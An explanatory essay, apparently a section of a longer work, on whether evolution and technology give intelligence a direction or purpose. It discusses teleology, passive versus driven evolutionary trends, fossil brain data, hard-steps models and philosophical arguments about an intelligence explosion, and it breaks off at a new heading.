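# Is Human Intelligence a Stopping Point? Direction, Purpose and the Meaning of Progress

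## What is the difference between a direction, an endpoint and a goal?

Some lineages of animals have become more intelligent over the past several hundred million years, and over the past few decades engineers have built machines that match or beat people at a growing number of mental tasks. Many people combine these facts into one story, in which intelligence has been rising for much of the history of life, humans are one step in the rise, and machines will take the next. Some, prominently the computer scientist Richard Sutton, add that humanity ought to welcome the next step or even help it along. Critics reply that a rise in intelligence is not necessarily an improvement.

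Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not very intelligent. A rat has a better claim to intelligence because it can feed itself in a sewer, a barn or a ship's hold. The definition allows any goal, so a system that excels at curing diseases and one that excels at spreading them could be equally intelligent.

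### Five claims in one story

The everyday story combines at least five claims:

1. Intelligence has risen.
2. It will rise past the human level.
3. Nothing can stop this.
4. The rise has a purpose.
5. The rise is good.

Read quickly, they sound like one thought. But each of the first four could be true while the one after it is false.

A child's height rises for fifteen years or so and then stops, and intelligence could likewise have risen for half a billion years only to level off near where people are now. If it does rise past the human level, that may be only because nobody stops it. If governments could halt the development of AI but never do, the rise will continue even though it could have been stopped.

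Something can be inevitable without having a purpose. The Sun will grow brighter over the next billion years whatever anyone does, and no astronomer thinks it does so in order to achieve something. A thing with a clear purpose, such as a thumbscrew, may also be bad. If some being had set up the universe to produce superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work), it would still make sense to ask whether that was a good plan.

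The gaps run the other way too. A good thing can happen by luck, with no purpose behind it, and a purpose can fail: most acorns never become oaks. There is also some tension inside the story as enthusiasts tell it, since nobody needs to help along what nothing can stop. (They could reply that people still affect how soon it comes and in what form. Fine, but then those are the things to argue about.)

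Evidence could, in principle, show whether intelligence has risen, whether it will pass the human level and whether anything could prevent that. Judging whether the rise is good also requires a standard of what is good, which measurements of intelligence can't provide. The claim about purpose is harder to classify as factual or evaluative, because people use "purpose", "goal" and "end" for several different things, some of which are matters of fact and some of which include a value judgement.

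### A trend without a goal, and a goal without a trend

A trend is a lasting change in one direction in some measured quantity. Consider a quantity that goes 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, where each step is half the size of the one before. After *n* steps it stands at

$$x_n = 200 - \frac{100}{2^n}$$

The fraction halves at every step but never becomes zero, so the quantity keeps rising without reaching 200. After ten steps it is about 199.9. The quantity is therefore "ever greater" but not "without limit".

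A limit is a value that a process cannot exceed, whether or not it ever gets there. An endpoint is the state in which a process stops. This series has a limit but no endpoint. If somebody stopped it at 175, it would have an endpoint below its limit.

Whether the series passes the human level depends on where that level is relative to the limit. The series passes a human level of 120 at the first step and one of 199 at the seventh, but it never passes one of 200 or more. So a limit on intelligence, if there is one, would not show that machines must stay near the human level, and an endless rise would not show that they will pass it. Early data may not help much in telling whether there is a limit, because 100 followed by 150 also fits a quantity that grows by half at each step, which continues to 225 and 337.5 and has no limit.

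A brick heating in an oven can follow the same series. If the brick starts at 100 degrees and the oven stays at 200, the gap between their temperatures shrinks by roughly the same proportion in each equal stretch of time, so measuring the brick's temperature at the right interval gives the same numbers. The brick's temperature has a trend, but the brick has no goal. If we turn the oven down far enough, the brick cools with it, because nothing in the brick works to keep its temperature rising.

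The oven's thermostat is the opposite case. It holds the temperature at 200 by switching the heat on and off, and the better it works, the flatter the temperature graph is. The biologist Francisco Ayala's *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970) gives a room thermostat as the simplest man-made example of a self-regulating system, meaning one with a mechanism that enables it to reach or keep a certain state despite outside disturbances. If the oven door is opened, the heat comes on. So a decent first test for a goal of this kind is to disturb the system and see whether it compensates, because a rising curve alone doesn't show that the system has one.

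### Two senses of "end"

The English word "end" can mean either the point where something stops or the purpose it serves. So can the Greek *telos*, which philosophers still use to mean a purpose. The classic attempt to separate the two meanings is in Aristotle's *Physics*, Book II, chapter 2. Aristotle first seems to equate them, saying that when a continuous change has a last stage, that stage is the end, the thing "for the sake of which" the change happens. He then adds that a last stage counts as an end only if it is also the best. His example is a poet's line about a dead man, which says that he now has the end for the sake of which he came into the world. Aristotle calls the line absurd, since death comes last in every life but nobody lives in order to be dead.

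His rule works well for growth. On his account, a growing thing moves toward the form of the mature plant or animal, which is both the last stage of growth and the best one. If we follow the organism into old age and death, the last stage is no longer the best.

In the next chapter he connects purpose to value more closely. Walking, purging, drugs and surgical instruments are all for the sake of health, because health is the good they lead to. He adds that it makes no difference whether we call this the good itself or the "apparent good", which allows for bad purposes. Someone who plots revenge acts for an end because revenge seems good to him, whether or not it is.

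Someone who calls superintelligence the end of history may mean that it will come last. That is a bold forecast, since something may well come after it. They may instead mean that it is the end in Aristotle's sense, which already implies that it is best. It would then be circular to argue that it is best because it is the end. They need some other argument that it is best, and once they have one, calling it an end adds very little.

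### Whose purpose?

Purpose is clearest when an agent has an outcome in mind. Ayala's example is picking up pencil and paper to write down his ideas about teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve. The agent pictures the result beforehand, and that picture helps cause the action, so the future result doesn't have to cause anything that came before it.

The parts of organisms also seem to have goals, but without a picture of the result. Eyes are for seeing, and kidneys regulate the salt in the blood. Biologists call this teleonomy, a word Colin Pittendrigh introduced in 1958 so that they could discuss apparent purpose without implying a planner. Ayala prefers to keep the older word, teleology, and define it carefully. On his account, a feature of an organism is there for an end if it is useful to the organism's survival or reproduction *and* that usefulness explains why the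 feature exists. A peacock's plumage pleases people, but that is not why peacocks have it, so pleasing people is not its purpose. The same criterion improves the test by disturbance. A pendulum at rest returns to its place after a push, which looks a bit like pursuing a goal, but Ayala does not count it because returning is of no use to the pendulum and nobody designed it to serve a purpose by returning.

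How can an unplanned process arrive at something that looks planned? Ayala works through a case with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He starts with a strain that cannot multiply without the amino acid histidine and that the antibiotic streptomycin kills. About one cell in 100 million happens to mutate to resistance, and about four in 100 million to growth without histidine. The chance of both in the same cell is about four in ten million billion, too small to expect even in a large laboratory culture. But add streptomycin to a culture of two or three billion cells, and the twenty or thirty resistant ones survive and multiply back into billions. Move those to a plate with streptomycin and no histidine, and about a hundred of them start to form colonies. The result is a population with both properties, and no bacterium aimed at it. (The experimenter did, by choosing the two environments. In the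 wild nobody chooses them.)

The example also shows why functions in organisms are not evidence that evolution as a whole has a purpose. Which traits spread depends on which organisms reproduce in their current environment, not on challenges that will arise later. Ayala grants that natural selection is end-directed in a thin sense, because it increases reproductive efficiency and produces organs that have functions, but he denies that it tends toward any specific kind of organism. He notes that most species that ever lived went extinct, which illustrates how a last stage can differ from a goal.

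The boldest use of the word "goal" ascribes a purpose to an entire history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* presents the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel as the most developed case. Hegel held that world history gradually manifests what he called Spirit, whose essence is freedom, in four stages from the ancient East to the Prussia of his own day. Karl Marx also thought history had a goal, but for him it was the liberation of human capacities through the growth of society's material and technological resources. Views like these treat progress as both purposeful and inevitable, but something can have a goal and never reach it, as when a thermostat breaks or an acorn is eaten.

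Immanuel Kant, by contrast, wrote of a hidden plan of nature but may have meant only that people should think *as if* there were one, so that hope and responsible action make sense. The encyclopedia calls this reading contentious. On this reading, progress comes from human reason, the friction between people's wish for company and their wish to dominate, and institutions such as republics under the rule of law. These make progress possible but don't guarantee it, so history can have a tendency without having a purpose.

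A process can also involve many people's purposes without having one of its own. Every driver in a traffic jam is trying to get somewhere, but the jam itself has no destination. This distinction matters more for machines than for evolution, because people design machines on purpose. Ayala calls the ends that watches and taps get from their makers "external" teleology, and the term fits AI systems well enough. But each engineer and company can have an aim without the long rise in machine capabilities having a further aim of its own.

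### Direction plus improvement

Calling a change "progress" says more than calling it a trend, but less than saying it has a purpose. In the abstract of *Human Evolution and Progress*, an essay that CARTA, a research centre on human origins, dates to 2017, Ayala defines progress as directional change that is also an improvement. The first part of this definition is descriptive and the second is evaluative. Other writers on biology still use it, including De Cesare (2026), who argues in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory* that living things have their own kind of value, by which adaptation to a local environment can count as improvement. *Values in evolutionary biology* notes that people might also apply the idea of progress to civilizations, scientific theories and technical artefacts.

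Moya and Latorre (2024) explain in *Francisco J. Ayala* that "better" in Ayala's sense of progress need not mean morally good. It can mean more efficient, more abundant or more complex. So even if intelligence has progressed, in the sense that later animals handle information better than earlier ones, the fifth claim in the list would remain open.

And everything turns on *better at what*. Ayala counts the ability to obtain and process information about the environment among the most meaningful criteria, and by that one humans come out on top. But he also points out that bacteria can synthesize all their own components, while humans depend on other organisms. By the standard of self-sufficiency, the long line of descent that leads to humans is a decline. The facts about bacteria and humans are the same either way; only the standard has changed. (A standard of improvement need not be a final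 state to aim at, either. People can also count the present problems that they have overcome.)

Ayala adds two pairs of terms that make claims of progress easier to check. One pair separates uniform progress from net progress. Progress is uniform if every later member of a sequence is better than every earlier one, and net if later members are better on average, despite setbacks. If higher scores are better, the sequence 3, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9 shows net progress, because the first three scores average four and the last three average more than seven. The progress is not uniform, because the score drops twice. The eighteenth-century French writers Turgot and Condorcet saw human history roughly as net progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that even war and conquest could be part of a long-term improvement.

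The other distinction is between general and particular progress. General progress occurs in all the sequences under consideration and throughout their length, while particular progress occurs only in some of them or for part of the time. For example, if we consider the sequence above together with one that stays at 3 throughout, there is particular progress but no general progress.

Someone who says that life has made progress in intelligence can mean, at most, net and particular progress. Most lineages have died out, and bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms with no nervous system, are still, as Moya and Latorre note, the most diverse and abundant organisms on the planet. These facts are compatible with a rise in intelligence in a few lineages, which is a much smaller claim than that life as a whole has moved toward intelligence.

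## Does evolution tend toward greater intelligence?

The simplest explanation for a rise in intelligence would be a built-in tendency for living things to become more intelligent. Many biologists of the late nineteenth century believed in built-in tendencies of some kind. The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word orthogenesis (roughly, "straight-line origin") in 1893, and Theodor Eimer made it popular five years later. According to this theory, something inside organisms pushes their evolution along a fixed line, whether or not the changes help them to survive. Eimer thought the cause was purely material. The botanist Carl Nägeli had earlier proposed an "inner perfecting principle", and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, later claimed that evolution was heading for a final "Omega Point".

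Eimer's examples included horses, whose fossils seemed to run in a straight line from a small animal with several toes to a large one with a single toe. Closer study of the fossils has since shown that horses did not evolve in a straight line. From about 55 to 20 million years ago, they stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms. After that they diversified, and some lineages grew while others stayed the same size or shrank. The history looks like a steady trend toward larger size because the only surviving genus happens to be a large one. It would not look that way if the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had survived instead.

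Orthogenesis had another problem: nobody ever found the inner force, and once biologists had combined genetics with natural selection they no longer needed one. Selection can move a lineage in one direction for a long time simply because the same thing keeps being useful. (Some mutations also arise more often than others, which can nudge evolution one way, but a nudge has no goal.)

Natural selection might still favour intelligence in most places at most times, in which case evolution would tend toward it without any inner drive. The cleverest animals alive today are surely cleverer than the cleverest of 500 million years ago, but this is weaker evidence for such a tendency than it seems.

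### How the maximum can rise when nothing pushes it up

Suppose 10,000 lineages start at zero, the lowest point on some scale. At each step, every lineage moves up or down one with equal odds, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After 100 steps, the average is about 8 and the highest lineage is at about 39. Yet roughly half are at 6 or lower, nearly three quarters are at 10 or lower, and fewer than 4 in 100 are above 20.

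Away from the wall at zero, no step favoured increase. The average rose because the lineages spread out and the wall left them only one way to spread. After *n* steps it is approximately

$$\text{average} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

so it takes four times as many steps to double it. The record goes on rising for as long as the walk lasts, only ever more slowly. But the lineage that holds the record at 39 is exactly as likely to go down next as to go up.

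In 1994 the palaeontologist Daniel McShea called this kind of rise a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which most lineages are biased toward increase wherever they are on the scale. *Evolutionary Trends* uses body size as an example of a passive trend. If the founding species is about as small as its kind can be, the average size will grow even if being large is no advantage. McShea applied the distinction to intelligence in primates. If that trend is driven, we can expect intelligence to keep increasing, but if it is passive, most primate species, and especially one as intelligent as ours, are "just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it".

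Stephen Jay Gould's book *Full House* (1996) centers on the same idea. Life began about as simple as life can be, so it could only become more complex. Bacteria are still close to that minimum, and they are still the most common form of life. Gould thought that people see progress because they follow the most complex animals of each period, from trilobite to fish to ape, and forget everything else that was alive at the time. *The Pattern of Life's History* (Gould, 2001) adds that life consisted only of single-celled creatures for five-sixths of its history, which would be surprising if evolution were driven toward complexity.

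Gould compared the process to a drunkard's walk. Selection may have shaped every step of such a passive trend, provided that it favours greater complexity in some lineages about as often as it favours less in others. A tapeworm that has lost its gut is as well adapted as a crow with a large brain. Selection can even create the wall at the lower limit of complexity, by killing anything simpler. Critics have attacked Gould's comparison, and *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* takes him to mean that complexity is not a product of natural selection at all and that organisms merely wander into it, which a passive trend doesn't require.

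### Telling a push from a spread

Both kinds of trend raise the average and the maximum, so McShea proposed other tests, one of which is whether the minimum also rises. If each step in the example had an 80% chance of going up, the average after 100 steps would be 60, and even the lowest of the 10,000 lineages would have reached the high twenties. In the history of life the minimum has not risen, since bacteria still have no neurons. That rules out a strong upward push on all lineages, but not a weak one. If each step had a 55% chance of going up, the average would be about 14, compared with 8 when up and down are equally likely, but hundreds of lineages would still be within two steps of the wall.

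The wall also makes the overall distribution lopsided, with a cluster at the low end and a long tail at the high end. It shouldn't have this effect on a branch of the family tree that started far from it. If that branch's members spread evenly in both directions, the trend is probably passive. If the branch has the same long upper tail as the whole, something may also be pushing its members up.

The most direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts the rises and falls. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that the ancestor has to start well above the minimum, because the descendants of an ancestor at the minimum will mostly be higher under either kind of trend. Palaeontologists can rarely be sure that one fossil species descended from another, so they often compare earlier and later members of the same group instead.

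McShea applied all three tests to the complexity of backbones in a limited set of fossils. According to *Where is the Progress?*, a review of his and Gould's work, all three indicated a passive trend. This result for backbones does not carry over to brains. It also does not carry over to other scales, because a trend can be passive across life as a whole but driven within some branch.

### What fossil brains show

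Nobody can give a fossil an intelligence test, so researchers measure the inside of the skull. Most of what they measure is really body size. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* puts the share of variation in brain size that body size explains at up to 95 per cent, although animals of the same weight can still differ tenfold. Harry Jerison's *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973) therefore compared each brain with the brain one would expect in a mammal of that weight:

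$$EQ = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}}$$

Both masses are in grams, and an average mammal scores 1. A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain scores about 7. Jerison compared hoofed mammals and carnivores from successive geological ages and reported that relative brain size had risen in both groups. Many biologists came to assume that it had risen in mammals generally.

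Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, tested that assumption. Earlier researchers had often inferred evolutionary history from how brain size varies with body size among species. Shultz and Dunbar instead related the relative brain sizes of 511 living and fossil species to when each species first appeared. The trends differed widely between groups. According to the summary in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, relative brain size increased little in cats over their entire history, but increased at an accelerating rate in dogs and their relatives and in monkeys and apes. These differences are evidence against a single pressure toward larger brains acting on all mammals.

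Shultz and Dunbar also found that brains grew faster in groups where more of the living species form lasting social bonds. That could explain why some groups show a driven trend and others don't, but the link is contested. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports that solitary species of African mole-rat tend to have a proportionally larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, than social species do. The researcher John Flynn told Live Science, for *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains*, that he had found decreases as well as increases in relative brain size, and that he doubted one explanation would fit all mammals.

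The best evidence that evolution pushes toward greater intelligence comes from our own lineage. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brains of the earliest hominins (the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees) at about 350 millilitres, and those of late Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens* at an average of 1,499. Brain size thus increased fourfold in about seven million years.

How hominin brains grew larger is less clear. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 measured skulls to separate growth within species from differences between species. Since the family tree, the dates and the body weights are all uncertain, they ran their models on a thousand versions of the data. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their body size than earlier members. After accounting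 for this growth within species and for body size, the researchers found no further trend from one species to the next. The growth within species was also steeper in later species, and steepest in Neanderthals.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes long stretches without change, which are hard to reconcile with steady growth within each species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* fitted four models to hominin brains and scored them, where lower scores are better. The best model, which included both a direction and an acceleration, scored −23.38, but a model in which change sped up without a preferred direction was close behind at −21.93. Plain random change scored −14.58. These results suggest that hominin brain evolution was unusual and sped up, but the evidence for a steady trend toward larger brains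 is weaker than the fourfold increase suggests.

The trend toward larger brains did not hold for every hominin. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, two late members of our genus, had small brains. It is hard to say whether their brains shrank or never grew without knowing their ancestors. There is less doubt that *Homo sapiens* brains have become somewhat smaller since the late Palaeolithic.

This last fact also shows that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. While their brains were shrinking, people learned to farm, cross oceans and live in orbit. Much of that ability lies in what they teach one another, which can't be seen in a skull. Size is a poor guide even to what a brain contains. *Neocortex expansion is linked to size variations in gene families* notes that large brains generally have fewer neurons in a given volume and more cells of other kinds. A sperm whale's brain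 can weigh over nine kilograms, six or seven times as much as a human brain, but no one concludes that whales are more intelligent than people by the same factor.

Relative brain size is also a flawed measure of intelligence, because it rises when the body gets smaller. A person who loses weight has a larger brain relative to their body but is no more intelligent. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* (2026) attributes the last burst of relative brain size in humans largely to a decrease in body size.

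### Many roads to cleverness

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues in *Life's Solution* (2003) that the most striking thing about evolution is how often separate lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. In his view, accounts of evolution as random spread miss this pattern, called convergence. Eyes that form images, for example, may have evolved some forty times. If intelligence is a solution of this kind, something like us was always likely to evolve.

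Complex cognition has evolved more than once. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) review the animal evidence, including tool use in crows and octopuses and gaze-following in wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes. The octopus is the clearest case of independent evolution, since its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny and rather unintelligent marine worm. Intelligence in crows and apes evolved less independently than it appears, because both inherited a vertebrate brain. According to *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, relative brain size and complexity rose in parrots, crows and whales some 20 million years before they did in humans.

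But repetition alone does not show a bias. In the random walk above, about 35 of the 10,000 lineages end at 30 or higher, each by its own route, without any bias toward high values. I think Conway Morris is right that a brain which plans and remembers is too intricate to arise by drift, so selection must have favored intelligence in each of these lineages. This means that lineages have repeatedly evolved ways of life in which intelligence is an advantage, but it doesn't follow that most ways of life are like that.

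An arms race could turn occasional selection for intelligence into sustained selection. If predators get better at finding prey, prey have to get better at hiding, and predators then have to improve again. Social animals compete with members of their own species, so as average intelligence rises, each individual needs more of it to keep up. This would be a driven trend with no inner force or goal. Püschel and colleagues consider the accelerating growth they found consistent with this kind of feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

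An evolutionary arms race favours whatever works using the fewest resources, which may be speed, armour, poison or more offspring rather than greater intelligence. Large brains burn a lot of energy, and animals that have them mature late and need more care from their parents. Cats have been in an arms race with their prey for as long as they have existed, yet their brains have barely grown relative to their bodies.

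### Was human intelligence a long shot?

A separate question is how likely evolution was to produce anything like humans at all. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter based an answer on a coincidence. He took the Sun's stable life to be about 10 billion years and noted that humans appeared about halfway through. The lifetimes of stars have no obvious connection to the pace of evolution, so it is puzzling that the time humans took to appear is so close to the Sun's lifetime.

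Carter compared how long intelligent observers typically take to evolve with how long a star lasts, and considered three possibilities. If observers typically evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If the two times were about equal, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If observers typically needed far longer, almost no planets would ever have them, and on the few that did, they would have to appear before the star died, probably not early in its life. Carter chose the third possibility. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution led to observers, so our existence is no evidence that it usually does.

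The improbability, on this view, is in a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet has. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected timing. If *n* hard steps all happen to fit into a habitable lifetime *T*, then on average the step numbered *m* comes at

$$t_m = \frac{m}{n+1}\,T$$

The steps are spread evenly through the available time, however improbable each one was. Carter's figures fit a single hard step, which should come halfway through. Later estimates put the Earth's habitable lifetime at only 5 or 6 billion years, so humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through it, and four steps fit best. Watson then allows for delays before the next step could occur. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells took a billion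 years or more to change the planet. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit falls to two or three steps, including the appearance of humans.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. (Such lists often borrow from the "major transitions" in evolution, which biologists drew up for another purpose.) Because each seems to have happened only once, advocates of hard steps infer that each was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations.

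Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic organelles independently of plants 90 to 140 million years ago, and biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have filled the available space and kept out later ones.

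Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because the air previously held too little oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. On this account, the environment gives evolution a coarse direction, since rising oxygen opens more and more ways to live without closing all the old ones. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted the hard steps or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

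Their case seems to me much better for the early steps than for the last one. Oxygen explains why there were no humans 500 million years ago, but it can't explain the 400 million years that have passed since there was enough of it. Humans may have crowded out rivals such as the Neanderthals, but they could not have crowded out anything that lived before them. Watson makes a similar point: he sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and so he counts our own origin as an unlikely step. (Mills and colleagues reply in effect that traces of a very old industrial civilization might be hard to recognize. They might, but that is not evidence that there was one.)

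Observations could settle part of the dispute. If there are no hard steps, many sufficiently old Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres, whereas Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find none with an oxygen-rich biosphere like ours. But finding oxygen on many planets would show only that photosynthesis evolves easily. Astronomers would need to detect technology on other planets to learn whether it also arises easily.

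### Which trend claims survive

We can safely conclude that the maximum level of intelligence has risen, even though intelligence is hard to measure. It is nearly as safe to conclude that evolution can produce complex cognition from quite different starting points. Driven trends toward greater intelligence are plausible in particular groups, such as monkeys and apes, and new skull finds will strengthen or weaken the evidence for them. The claim that life as a whole tends toward intelligence has very little support. Whether human-level intelligence was likely to appear somewhere, given enough time, remains an open question, and we can't answer it from a single planet that already has observers on it.

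Even a trend driven by selection may not continue. In the dog family of North America, lineages evolved larger and larger bodies, presumably because size was an advantage to each animal, but the larger species were more likely to go extinct, which worked against the trend. The Neanderthals may be a similar case among hominins. In the data of Püschel and colleagues, their brain size increased faster over evolutionary time than that of any other hominin, yet they are extinct.

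## Is human intelligence close to a limit?

Evolution may never produce anything cleverer than *Homo sapiens*, but engineers could still build machines that are cleverer. How far those machines could exceed human intelligence depends on the limits on intelligence, which could be of two quite different kinds.

A limit of degree restricts how fast a mind works, how much it can hold in memory or how many copies of it can work at once. A limit of kind restricts which thoughts it can have at all. Someone who does sums at a tenth of the usual speed is limited in degree but still gets the same answers. A chimpanzee will not follow the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, however much time it has. So a machine could surpass people in degree, by doing what they do a million times faster, or in kind, by having ideas that no human could follow.

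A lack of knowledge is easily mistaken for a limit on what a kind of mind can understand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A person in 1517 who looked at the design of an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A patient teacher could have explained it to that person, but nobody can explain it to a chimpanzee.

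### What holds brains back

The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. A larger brain would need more food, and for most of history many people barely had enough. A baby's head also has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which limits the size of the brain at birth, though Caesarean sections have loosened that limit. Nerve signals are also slow, travelling at about 100 metres per second in the fastest fibres, and few neurons fire more than a few hundred times a second.

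Machines don't have these constraints. Signals in optical fibre travel about two million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. These ratios don't measure intelligence, since a computer may need far more energy than a brain to do the same job. Hardware also has limits. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across. But these limits have different causes from the limits on brains, so it would be a strange coincidence if both stopped intelligence at the same level.

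Copying may matter as much as speed. Each new person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a trained program can run on a second computer as soon as someone copies the file. People also combine their abilities rather badly. MIRI cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. People share ideas slowly through speech, and copies of a program may be able to share much more with each other, though they won't necessarily work well together.

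In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that intelligence stops near our level. Once a species has language, he says, culture binds its members into large societies and natural selection no longer favours higher intelligence, so other species in the universe would stop at about our level too. The argument is doubtful, because some people still have more children than others, partly for genetic reasons. But even if human intelligence levelled off because natural selection stopped favouring it, that doesn't show that it can't increase by other means. Miles's claim is about natural evolution, and he himself worries about advanced AI, mainly because it might lack compassion.

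### The argument for an intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the classic argument that machines would become far more intelligent than humans. Good, a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuits, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

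The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

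Each premise holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers notes that Good expected his machine by 2000. Chalmers himself allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that a computer could do this. Chalmers answers that the artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build something that relies on them too. Others object that such a system would lack real understanding, but Chalmers's argument concerns only how the system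 behaves.

He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that this argument is weaker if evolution needed enormous luck, and Watson's work on hard steps suggests that it may have. But that luck matters less to engineers, because they can study billions of working brains and what people have written.

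The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods can't be extended beyond that level. Imitating an average brain more exactly, for example, wouldn't make the AI more intelligent than that brain. Machine learning can be extended, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Anyone who rejects the premise has to believe that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that there is no practical way to get from human-level AI to something more intelligent. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper limit, and the constraints on brains make it even more surprising.

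Even the mathematician John von Neumann did not take over the world, but MIRI argues that this is poor evidence of a limit on intelligence, because all humans have nearly the same brain. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for selection to build on. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal in a species, and its cleverest members show little about what other designs could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have shown little about whether any primate could reach the Moon.

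The third premise is the weakest. It requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a first gain of 10 per cent led to gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations of machines there were. Chalmers thinks a gain of 10 per cent would more likely lead to breakthroughs, and so to a larger gain in the next generation. His evidence is that small differences between people can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing comparable.

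Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this is far too little evidence. It comes from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design computers, so the example is about a talent for design rather than intelligence. These are good objections to Chalmers's evidence, but they leave open whether the thesis is true.

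Another way to resist all three premises is to deny that intelligence is a single dimension, as Kelly (2017) does in *The AI Cargo Cult*. If it isn't, "more intelligent than any human" may have no clear meaning. But Chalmers can make his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and other abilities that tend to rise with it. Which abilities would do so is an open question. Greater skill at programming could plausibly bring greater skill at science, but it is harder to see why it would bring wisdom or happiness.

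### Are there thoughts that humans cannot have?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human minds can create and understand any explanation, much as a simple computer can run any program given enough memory and time. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, he concludes that nothing in the universe is beyond human understanding and that there is no categorical difference between people and a superintelligent AI. In his view, an artificial mind that could explain things would be a person, a position that also appears in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*.

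When Deutsch appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults have trouble with tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Could all of them explain quantum computing? A defender of Deutsch can reply that they lack knowledge or interest rather than capacity, but it is hard to think of a test that would show this.

The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* points out that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. People also can't wipe their brains and start again with different basic concepts. Quantitative limits, such as those on memory and speed, can therefore become limits on what people can understand at all. A person checking one step per second would need about 32,000 years to get through an explanation with a trillion essential steps. The LessWrong commenter alanf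 answers that if people learn to build artificial minds, memory and speed will no longer limit human understanding. But if a computer checks the trillion steps and reports that they are correct, it isn't obvious that any human has understood them.

Whether human intelligence is a stopping point depends little on whether Deutsch is right about universality. Even if he is right that machines cannot have thoughts beyond human reach, they could still do in an afternoon what would take a human research team a century, which would make them more capable for practical purposes. If he is wrong, they may also have thoughts that humans cannot.

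### Can there be intelligence in general?

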